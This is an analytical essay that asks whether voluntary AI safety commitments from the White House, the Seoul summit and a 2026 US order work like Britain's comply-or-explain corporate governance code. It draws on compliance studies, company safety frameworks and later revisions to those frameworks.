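# Do voluntary AI commitments outside the EU work like comply-or-explain?

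## What comply-or-explain requires, and how to test for it

Comply-or-explain lets a company depart from a code but requires it to state the departure publicly and give its reasons. It began in Britain in the early 1990s as a way to improve how company boards work, and it still applies to companies with shares listed there. Ordinary law, by contrast, requires every company to do the same thing or face a penalty. Under pure soft law, meaning written standards of conduct that no court or regulator can directly enforce, a company may ignore the standard and tell nobody.

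Outside the European Union, governments have mostly asked AI developers for voluntary promises, and three sets matter here. In the 2023 White House commitments, leading AI companies promised the US government that they would test their models before release, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limits. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers of frontier AI (general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence) promised to publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and limit severe risks from those models. The G7's Hiroshima Process Code of Conduct, from 2023, lists actions for organisations that build advanced AI, which report on their practices through a questionnaire run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. How closely any of these resembles comply-or-explain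 depends on what the British model requires and how well it has worked in Britain.

### From the Cadbury Report to the present code

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Adrian Cadbury. Investors had lost confidence in company accounts. Two groups, Coloroll and Polly Peck, had collapsed suddenly after publishing apparently healthy figures, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Access the report*. The committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) contained a Code of Best Practice for boards. This code is widely seen as the first comply-or-explain governance code, according to *Cadbury Report*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW.

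The Cadbury Committee had considered a statute but thought it would work less well than a voluntary code coupled with disclosure. A statute would impose a minimum standard, and boards would be more likely to comply with its letter than with its spirit. A code would allow for differences between companies, and shareholders would press the laggards. The Stock Exchange also intended to make the statement of compliance a continuing condition of listing, which it could enforce in some cases by formal public censure. The committee warned that if companies did not support the code, legislation would probably follow.

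The FRC now maintains the successor document, the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024). It contains broad principles, which every company must apply, and more specific provisions, each a separate expectation that a company may choose not to meet. The duty to report comes from the listing rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator. *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* (2024) requires a listed company to state in its annual report whether it complied with all relevant provisions throughout the year. If not, it must name the provisions it departed from, give the period of any continuing departure and explain its reasons.

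The rule sets no standard for how good the reasons must be, so shareholders judge them. Under the code, shareholders have "every right to challenge explanations if they are unconvincing", but should take account of the company's circumstances when they do.

### A former chief executive becomes chair

Suppose a listed manufacturer wants its retiring chief executive, who has sat on the board for seven years, to become its chair. Under Provision 9 of the code, the chair should be independent on appointment, and a chief executive should not become chair of the same company. The Cadbury Committee wanted chairs who could stand back from the day-to-day running of the business, but this chair would have only just stopped running it and would be overseeing a successor's changes to their own former strategy.

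The company may still make the appointment. In this exceptional case, Provision 9 says the board should consult major shareholders beforehand, give its reasons to all shareholders at the time of the appointment, and publish them on the company's website. Under the listing rule, the annual report must then name Provision 9 and give the reasons at the end of the year. Provision 19 says a chair should not stay beyond nine years from first joining the board, and the seven years as a director count towards that limit. In two years' time, the company will therefore have to explain again or find a new chair.

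*Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting*, the FRC's March 2026 guidance, quotes real examples of empty explanations, which any company could give about any chair. One company reported that its non-executive directors (those with no management job) had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". Another wrote only that it had "fully explained and justified" the matter at the time of appointment.

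The same guidance has five criteria for a good explanation. The explanation should give the background, offer a convincing rationale, consider the risks and what the company is doing about them, state whether and when the company intends to comply, and be understandable and persuasive. The manufacturer might explain that it is halfway through building a plant that depends on contracts the former chief executive negotiated, and that the board interviewed two outside candidates, neither of whom had run a project of that size. It could add that, to reduce the risk of the new chair overruling the new chief executive, the senior independent director will lead the chief executive's appraisal and the other non-executives will meet alone every quarter. It could also commit to the chair leaving when the plant opens, in two years at the latest.

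This explanation gives a shareholder enough detail to dispute the decision. They could argue, for example, that a consultancy contract would have kept the negotiator's knowledge without giving them the chair. The shareholder can also check in two years whether the chair has gone. Some companies do write explanations like this. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) commends a company that kept an executive chair, contrary to Provisions 9 and 19, and explained both the chair's particular value to the business and the checks it had placed on the role.

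### How well it works in company law

The best-known study of the British regime, *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), followed 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004, under a successor to Cadbury's code. It found that compliance rose, but that companies that departed from the code often used standard explanations.

An earlier version, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud's *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2005), gives the detailed counts. It covers 1,286 company-years of reporting on eight provisions, or 10,288 cases in which a company could comply or not. Companies complied in 8,712 of them (84.7%). The average compliance rate per provision rose from 76.7% at the start of the period to 91.4% at the end.

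That leaves 1,576 departures, and on average 17% of departures came with no explanation. These companies had failed to do the one thing that comply-or-explain makes compulsory, so they were not using the code's flexibility. The share stayed roughly constant for most of the period, and it was above a quarter for three of the provisions, including the one on having a majority of independent non-executives.

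When a company gave a reason for a departure, Arcot and colleagues counted it as specific if it contained verifiable facts about that company's circumstances, and as general if it did not. BBA gave a specific reason for not having named a senior independent director in 1998: three non-executives had joined within the past year, and the board needed time to settle. Wilson Bowden, whose chairman was also its chief executive, gave a general one in 2001, assuring shareholders that this "does not work to the disadvantage of the Company or its shareholders". For most provisions, only about one departure in five had a specific explanation. Even that count is generous, because the economists did not assess whether the reasons made business sense.

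Shareholders are supposed to judge companies' explanations for departing from the code, but they seemed indifferent to how good those explanations were. Quality may have mattered, because among companies that departed from the code, share returns differed significantly with the quality of their explanations, whereas companies that complied did not significantly outperform those that did not.

These data are more than twenty years old. The FRC's annual reviews provide more recent figures, based on a sample of company reports (100 in each of the last two years). The number of companies disclosing at least one departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025, then rose to 39, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (November 2026). Some companies clearly set out their reasons, the risks and the expected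 duration, but the FRC found that the quality of explanations was inconsistent and still needed improvement. In a separate count, the accountancy firm Grant Thornton put the share of companies not complying in full at 31%, down from 35% in 2024.

The long fall in departures and the recent rise are both hard to interpret. Part of the fall looks like real compliance, since a provision on executives' pensions that once drew many explanations drew only three in 2025. The rise does not necessarily mean that boards have grown bolder, because the 2026 review was the first against the new code and found slightly more departures among small companies. In its March guidance, the FRC also reported that several companies had claimed full compliance when they had departed from a provision without disclosing it. A low count of departures can therefore reflect good practice, reluctance to depart from the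 code, or false reporting, and the count alone does not show which.

Companies may be timid about departing from the code because investors, advisers and companies themselves have come to view departures with suspicion. The FRC (2026) acknowledged this when it introduced the guidance, and said that companies therefore declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve shareholders better. A former supporter of the system from Standard Life Investments argues in *From principles to prosperity*, published by the Institute of Directors (IoD), that large index funds hold shares in thousands of companies and have few people to read explanations, so a company that departs from any of the code's 41 provisions invites trouble and gains nothing. This former supporter would replace comply-or-explain with a requirement that companies describe how they apply the principles.

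On this record, the British regime has been rather good at getting companies to comply but fairly poor at getting them to explain when they don't. Its explanations are poor even with a binding reporting rule, an annual review and owners with money at stake. A voluntary AI regime without these would need some substitute for them.

### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU's voluntary code for AI rests on binding law. The AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, accompanied by the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered three weeks earlier (European Commission, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A provider can sign the code and use it to show that it meets the Act. A provider that does not sign has the same legal obligations and must show by other means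 that it meets them. This resembles comply-or-explain but is stricter. The British manufacturer meets the listing rule once it has properly explained its choice of chair, but an AI provider that explains why it rejected the code must still satisfy the Act another way. The provider's explanation is also mainly for the regulator, whereas the British company must explain itself to its shareholders in public.

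### Five questions to ask of a voluntary regime

The British model depends on several parts, and a regime can have some of them without the others. The questions below cover the parts one at a time. They concern reporting and don't test whether a company does what it promised, although that is much easier to find out under a regime that does well on them.

1. Are the provisions precise enough for a yes or no? Either a former chief executive chairs the board or not, so a company cannot be vague about whether it has departed from Provision 9. The code's principles are different. One of them is that a chair should demonstrate "objective judgement", and no board will report that its chair lacks it. This is why the listing rules ask companies how they have applied the principles, and ask for compliance or reasons only on the provisions.

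2. Must the company answer provision by provision? A British company need not write a line on every provision. It can declare that it complied with all of them, or with all except those it names. Either way its statement covers each provision, and an omission amounts to a claim of compliance that somebody can show to be false. A general account of a company's good practices does not have this effect, however long it is.

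3. Must the company give reasons for departures? Without this duty there may still be disclosure, in the sense of a company making its practices public, but a reader has to work out alone where the practice falls short of the code and why.

4. Who checks that the answer exists and is true? In Britain the checking is patchy. Auditors must review the compliance statement only for Provision 6, on how staff can raise concerns, and Provisions 24 to 29, on audit, risk and internal control. Provision 9 is outside their task. That does little harm, because anyone can look up who chairs a company and what job that person held before. The question matters more for AI, since outsiders usually cannot see whether a developer ran the safety tests it describes.

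5. What follows from silence or a false answer? A listed company that leaves out the statement breaks a binding rule of the FCA. If the statement is there but feeble, the remedy lies with shareholders, who can vote against the directors at the annual re-election that the code recommends. The evidence above suggests that they seldom trouble to read so closely. A regime with no regulator and no shareholder vote behind it could still make silence costly, for instance through a government's credible threat to legislate, which is the threat the Cadbury Committee held over British boards in 1992.

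## The 2023 White House commitments: promises without a duty to report

The White House commitments are eight promises that AI companies made to the Biden administration. Sixteen companies signed in three rounds (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

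The July text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In brief, the companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find out what harm they could do, using both staff and outside experts;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, so that anyone who copies them has the model) against hackers and disloyal staff;
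4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example through bug bounties, which pay people for doing so;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for people to tell whether sound and images come from AI;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and on which uses are appropriate;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

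The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

### Which promises allow a yes or no

Parts of the text are precise enough to pass the first of the five questions. Commitment 3, for example, requires a company to limit access to its weights to "those whose job function requires it", which it either does or doesn't do. Commitment 7 is much vaguer. Companies "commit generally" to goals such as giving power to their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. No company will report that it has failed to advance privacy, just as no British board will report that its chair lacks objective judgement. Commitment 1 falls between the two because it lists specific dangers, including a model's capacity to copy itself, but only requires companies to give them "significant attention".

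Even a fairly concrete provision can leave much open to interpretation. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman as saying of commitment 4 that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". The article also reported that OpenAI's bounty excluded issues with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on the same commitment, on the grounds that it had expanded the bounty to cover them. OpenAI's practice may have changed in between, but nobody had asked the company for a yes or no answer, which would have settled the matter.

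The scope of the commitments is also unclear. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. It does not specify who decides whether a model is more powerful, or whether the frontier is fixed at July 2023 or moves as new models appear. If it moves, a company that always trails the leader slightly could release models for years without any of them being covered.

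The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares each new model with the company's own most advanced one. That closes the gap for companies behind the frontier, but the text is looser elsewhere, because companies need to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Each company therefore decides much of what it has promised, and does not have to tell anyone what it decided.

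### Reports on models, not on the promises

Commitment 6 includes a duty to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report must cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. Under commitment 1, the company also promises to describe its red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports.

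This disclosure can tell readers a lot about a model, but neither version of the text requires a company to state which of the eight commitments it has kept or to explain any departure. A company may even leave out results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible, and it doesn't have to say that it has done so. The answer to the second and third questions is therefore no.

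Meta's reply to a journalist suggests what a duty to report might have produced. Transformer reported in 2024 that Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test their models for self-replication, one of the dangers listed in commitment 1. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not test for it specifically but did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. This partial explanation acknowledges the departure and describes what Meta does instead, but it does not say why Meta skipped the test or whether it planned to add it. The explanation became public only because a journalist noticed the gap and asked.

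On the fourth and fifth questions, the text names nobody to check the companies and attaches no consequence to silence or a false answer. The commitments were backed by the prospect of law. The July document called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". That prospect was a weaker threat than the Cadbury Committee's, because British boards could hope to escape legislation by supporting the code. The White House said that new laws were needed in any case, so a company could not expect to avoid them by keeping its promises.

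### Scoring the companies

The commitments did not assign anyone to check whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues checked by breaking the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording, and scoring all 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 scores. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

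Two of the researchers scored every case independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and to differences in how detailed the companies' documentation was. The initial disagreement rate is a fair measure of how far the text falls short on the first question.

The average score was 53% in the full-length version of the paper, used here. (The abstract of the abridged conference version gives 54%, and the conference's web page 52%.) OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so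 the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| 3. Model-weight security | 3 | 17% |
| 4. Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| 5. Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
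| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The 92% score for watermarking overstates how well the companies did, because those without audio or image models got full marks by default. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

Model-weight security had the worst result, with an average score of 17% across the 16 companies. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each got two of the three points, and Amazon and Google got one each. These five averaged 53%, meaning they had published evidence for about half of what they promised. The other 11 scored zero because they had published none.

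Palantir is counted as a zero in the 17% average, but the paper's detailed tables give it all three points by default because, to the researchers' knowledge, it is not a frontier developer. On that basis, ten companies score zero and the average is 23%. Neither treatment is really satisfactory. Under comply-or-explain, Palantir would have had to say whether the provision applied to it, so the researchers would not have had to choose how to score it.

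### Silence or inaction

A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise. Suppose one company keeps its model weights on a locked-down system and tells nobody, while another keeps them on an ordinary office server. Both score zero, but only the second has broken its promise. The first may have a good reason for its silence, since describing its defences in detail could help a thief.

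Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from commitment 6, the companies never promised to publish evidence, so some may have kept their word without showing it. They still think it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because these were prominent public promises by companies that say they favour transparency. They add that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weight security, which suggests that the others could safely disclose more. They think a company that makes a public commitment should proactively disclose how it is meeting it, in a form that others can verify. They suggest, for example, a report after six months on what the company has done on each commitment.

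This is a good argument for treating silence as a failure of accountability. But the scores still don't measure whether companies kept their commitments, and the question in the paper's title remains largely unanswered for companies that published little. A British company's compliance statement implies that it complies with any provision it doesn't mention, whereas a White House signatory makes no claim about the commitments it doesn't mention.

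The seven indicators on public reporting differ from the others because they cover promises to publish. Only five companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, got the point for reporting safety evaluations. The other eleven did not necessarily break a promise. The researchers scored each company's flagship model whether or not it was more powerful than the industry frontier, but the scope clause limited the July signatories' reporting promise to models that were.

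A point can also mislead, because the researchers credited positive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### What happened when outsiders asked

At least eight of the signatories had published some account of how they were meeting the commitments. Wang and colleagues single out Anthropic's web page, which matches each of its promises to what it has done. On 18 December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, began writing to other companies to ask about their progress. It asked them to address the numbered commitments one by one, which is roughly what the second of the five questions is about, and to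 reply by 16 January.

Google replied a day late and did follow the numbering. Under commitment 3, it wrote that it develops, trains and stores its models within its own infrastructure, where it can apply its security framework. Wang and colleagues had given Google no point for storing its weights securely, but that may have been because Google had not disclosed how it stored them. Google's answer under commitment 3 did not mention a programme to detect insider threats, which the commitment also calls for, so a reader cannot tell whether Google had one.

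Amazon missed the deadline by twelve days. Its reply (Schrantz, 2025) did not follow the numbering and described the company's work in general terms, covering red-teaming, watermarks and membership of industry bodies. It stated that Amazon continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments". On security, it focused on how Amazon encrypts customers' data, which is different from protecting the weights of its own models. Neither company named a commitment it had not met. The Brennan Center's request had improved the form of Google's answer, but the Center could not make either company admit a departure from the commitments.

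After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they still planned to keep their commitments, and reported the responses in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent statements that did not answer the question; IBM used its statement to argue against mandatory third-party audits. FedScoop reported no reply from the other seven.

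These answers are a poor guide to what the companies did. The three companies that reaffirmed the commitments had all scored 50% or less, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers, did not reaffirm them. The commitments should still have applied under their own terms, because no regulations had replaced them. But a company could drop them without announcing it, and outsiders would have had trouble noticing.

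### The 2026 framework: access for the government, not the public

In June 2026, the Trump administration told agencies to design its own voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities, through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). A developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", a threshold that officials set through a classified testing process. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

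The order goes further than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it lets the government examine the model itself instead of relying on the company's description. But that access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and the order provides for officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not require companies or the government to publish which models went through the process, what the tests found or whether a developer declined to take part.

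The framework is also secret. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it. In October, he noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for the legal website Lawfare, that it was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. Without the text, outsiders cannot begin to answer the first of the five questions.

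Conner argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Both episodes also came before the framework was finished, so they are not penalties under it. They still give developers a good reason to cooperate, which the 2023 commitments largely did not. But the pressure is to satisfy officials in private. The public learned why the GPT-5.6 launch was limited because OpenAI chose to disclose the reason.

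## The 2024 Seoul commitments: a duty to publish a safety framework

The White House commitments let companies stay silent about whether they had kept their promises. That is harder under the Seoul commitments, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by a set date, and anyone can check whether it did. The UK and South Korean governments announced the commitments in May 2024 with 16 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). Another four, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), days before the follow-up summit in Paris, when the frameworks were due.

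### The eight commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, has eight commitments under three outcomes. The first outcome is about managing risk. Companies will:

- I: assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development and use, including before release;
- II: set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and check whether a model has crossed them;
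- III: describe how they will keep risks within those thresholds;
- IV: set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy it at all if they cannot bring the risk back down;
- V: keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

The second outcome is about accountability:

- VI: keep to commitments I to V, and assign people and resources to the job.

The third is about transparency:

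- VII: tell the public how they are implementing commitments I to VI, with an exception for sensitive information;
- VIII: explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess the company's risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework.

The companies also affirm almost everything on the White House list as current best practice, from red-teaming to work on the world's greatest challenges, but the transparency commitments do not cover that list.

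### A framework instead of a compliance statement

In the opening paragraph, the companies promise to show how they have met the commitments by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks. This promise does better on the first of the five questions than most of the White House text, because it is easy to check whether a company had published a framework by the Paris summit.

A framework is still not a compliance statement, because nothing obliges a company to go through the commitments one at a time. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in 2024. The December 2025 update compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then. Those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have no capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. This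 may or may not depart from commitment II, which also allows thresholds based on other things, such as estimates of risk. Cohere's framework also has no conditions for halting development or deployment, which seems to depart from commitment IV. A British company in Cohere's position would have to name the provision it had departed from and give its reasons.

Cohere explained that its framework leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of models copying themselves because it considers research on their likelihood still immature. Readers can dispute that reason, while most of the other frameworks don't include a reason specific enough to dispute for the risks they exclude.

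Each company also writes much of the standard by which outsiders will judge it. When a British company departs from Provision 9, the provision does not change and the departure remains visible, but a Seoul signatory that finds one of its thresholds inconvenient can rewrite it and have no departure to report. The text partly guards against this by saying that companies that change their approach will "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". This sentence is the closest the Seoul text comes to comply-or-explain, but it covers only changes of approach. It does not require a company to give the public a reason for failing to follow an unchanged framework or for never publishing one.

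### Withheld information and absent outsiders

Commitment VII lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company should still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government. So far this is rather like comply-or-explain, because the company may depart from full transparency on stated grounds but must do something else instead.

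As under the White House commitments, though, a company need not say that it has withheld anything. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and adds safeguards before release. The developer could sensibly give the test questions to a government institute, keep them out of the public report, and disclose this in one sentence of the report. Without that disclosure, a reader who finds no biological results cannot tell whether the developer withheld them or never ran the tests.

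Commitment VIII has the opposite problem. It creates quite a useful duty to disclose, but it sets no standard from which a company could depart. The words "how, if at all" mean that a company must answer but may answer "not at all". A company that involves no outsiders complies fully by saying so. It does not have to say why, because the text never states that companies should involve them.

The text again provides no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the commitments. The threat of legislation was also weak. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that a journalist asked the UK's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

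### Who has published

Ten of the original 16 signatories had probably published something by the Paris summit. The Midas Project (2025), an AI watchdog group, graded all 16 just after the deadline. It found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency. That fits later lists, on which ten of the original 16 have a framework, though xAI's was only a draft in February 2025.

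Counting Magic and Nvidia, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by May 2025, and the number seems to have stayed there. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still had 12 in December 2025 and named six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Evidence collected up to June 2026 for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows that Mistral and Zhipu still had not published one.

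IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices but has not published a framework for severe risks. Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists the two companies separately, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts eight signatories as having failed to honour the commitment, which must include both. The stricter count seems right for IBM, because signatories promised a framework focused on severe risks. Samsung might argue that it builds no frontier models and so has little to report, in which case a one-sentence explanation would have been enough.

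Of the eight, Mistral came closest to giving a reason. After it received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, it told Axios that its models are open-weight, so customers can build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral was objecting to the grade and did not mention its Seoul promise. Open weights are also a weak reason for having no framework. A developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it, so it has more need to decide beforehand what it would refuse to release.

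But Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers of the riskiest models give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. So it may have an unpublished framework that regulators can read.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, examined what the 12 published frameworks bind companies to do. The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them by importance, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion. They gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two more reviewed it.

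| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
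| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median was 18%. These are low marks against a deliberately high standard, and the researchers say that low scores may be natural in so young a field. A fairer benchmark is probably their "peer ceiling". A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall is not a matter of waiting for new science. (SaferAI helped G42 to write its framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.)

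The frameworks' wording matters more than their scores for judging whether companies keep their promises. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would accept. OpenAI's framework leaves all final decisions to the company's leadership, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, so whether a model meets it depends partly on what competitors have released. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such vagueness makes it difficult to determine whether companies have kept their commitments. Applying the five questions to Seoul therefore gives a yes or no on whether a company has a framework, but not on whether the company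 follows it.

The Midas Project reached a similar view using a less precise measure, letter grades. Its best grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and it gave six companies an F. It also found the risk thresholds vague across all companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The Midas Project is an advocacy group, and its grades combine whether a company published a framework with how good the framework was, so it is hard to judge either from the grades alone. They are useful mainly as evidence that the promise was specific enough for an outsider to check within days of the deadline.

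SaferAI's researchers, like Wang and colleagues, scored only what companies had published, so their scores don't measure what the companies did. In its index, the Future of Life Institute counts Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. Its assessment of Anthropic relies at least partly on what the company said in a survey.

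xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 shows that a company can publish a safety framework without following through on it. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released the model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4's results on cyber tests also exceeded specific capability thresholds in xAI's February draft. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

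### Changing the framework, with and without reasons

The Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach if they publish their reasons, and several have now done so. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's February 2025 draft with its final August version and found that "would" had often become "may". For example, the draft committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but under the final version it "may notify" them. xAI also removed a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards.

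Google DeepMind's third version, from September 2025, was also looser in places. The second version had set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The third refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces three named review councils with an "appropriate governance function" and allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. However, it extends the framework to manipulation and misalignment. The researchers found no clear justification for the weaker passages in either company's framework. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether a company made the changes because it had learned something or simply lowered its standard.

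Anthropic, by contrast, published extensive reasoning when it revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues summarise the central reason as a collective action problem, in which a company that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage while its competitors carry on.

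Anthropic kept its promise to give reasons for changes. Its explanation was substantive enough for critics to answer, and METR's policy director warned in response that without sharp thresholds, the danger could build up gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

It is unclear whether Anthropic still complies with commitment IV. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and the text makes no exception for a company whose competitors continue. Companies may change how they meet the commitments, but that does not obviously include dropping part of one. Under comply-or-explain, Anthropic would have had to state whether it was now departing from commitment IV. The Seoul text does not require this, so a company can explain a change to its own policy at length without saying whether it still keeps its promise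 to governments. Anthropic has since revised the policy several more times, reaching version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk, and its reviewers largely share its concerns, but at least Anthropic's change is not in dispute.

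### Outside reviews of whether companies comply

Outsiders can compare two versions of a company's framework, but they cannot see whether the company follows either, and the Seoul text does not provide for anyone to check. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent party do so. The reviewer would read internal reports, interview staff and perhaps examine technical systems, then judge whether the company follows its framework.

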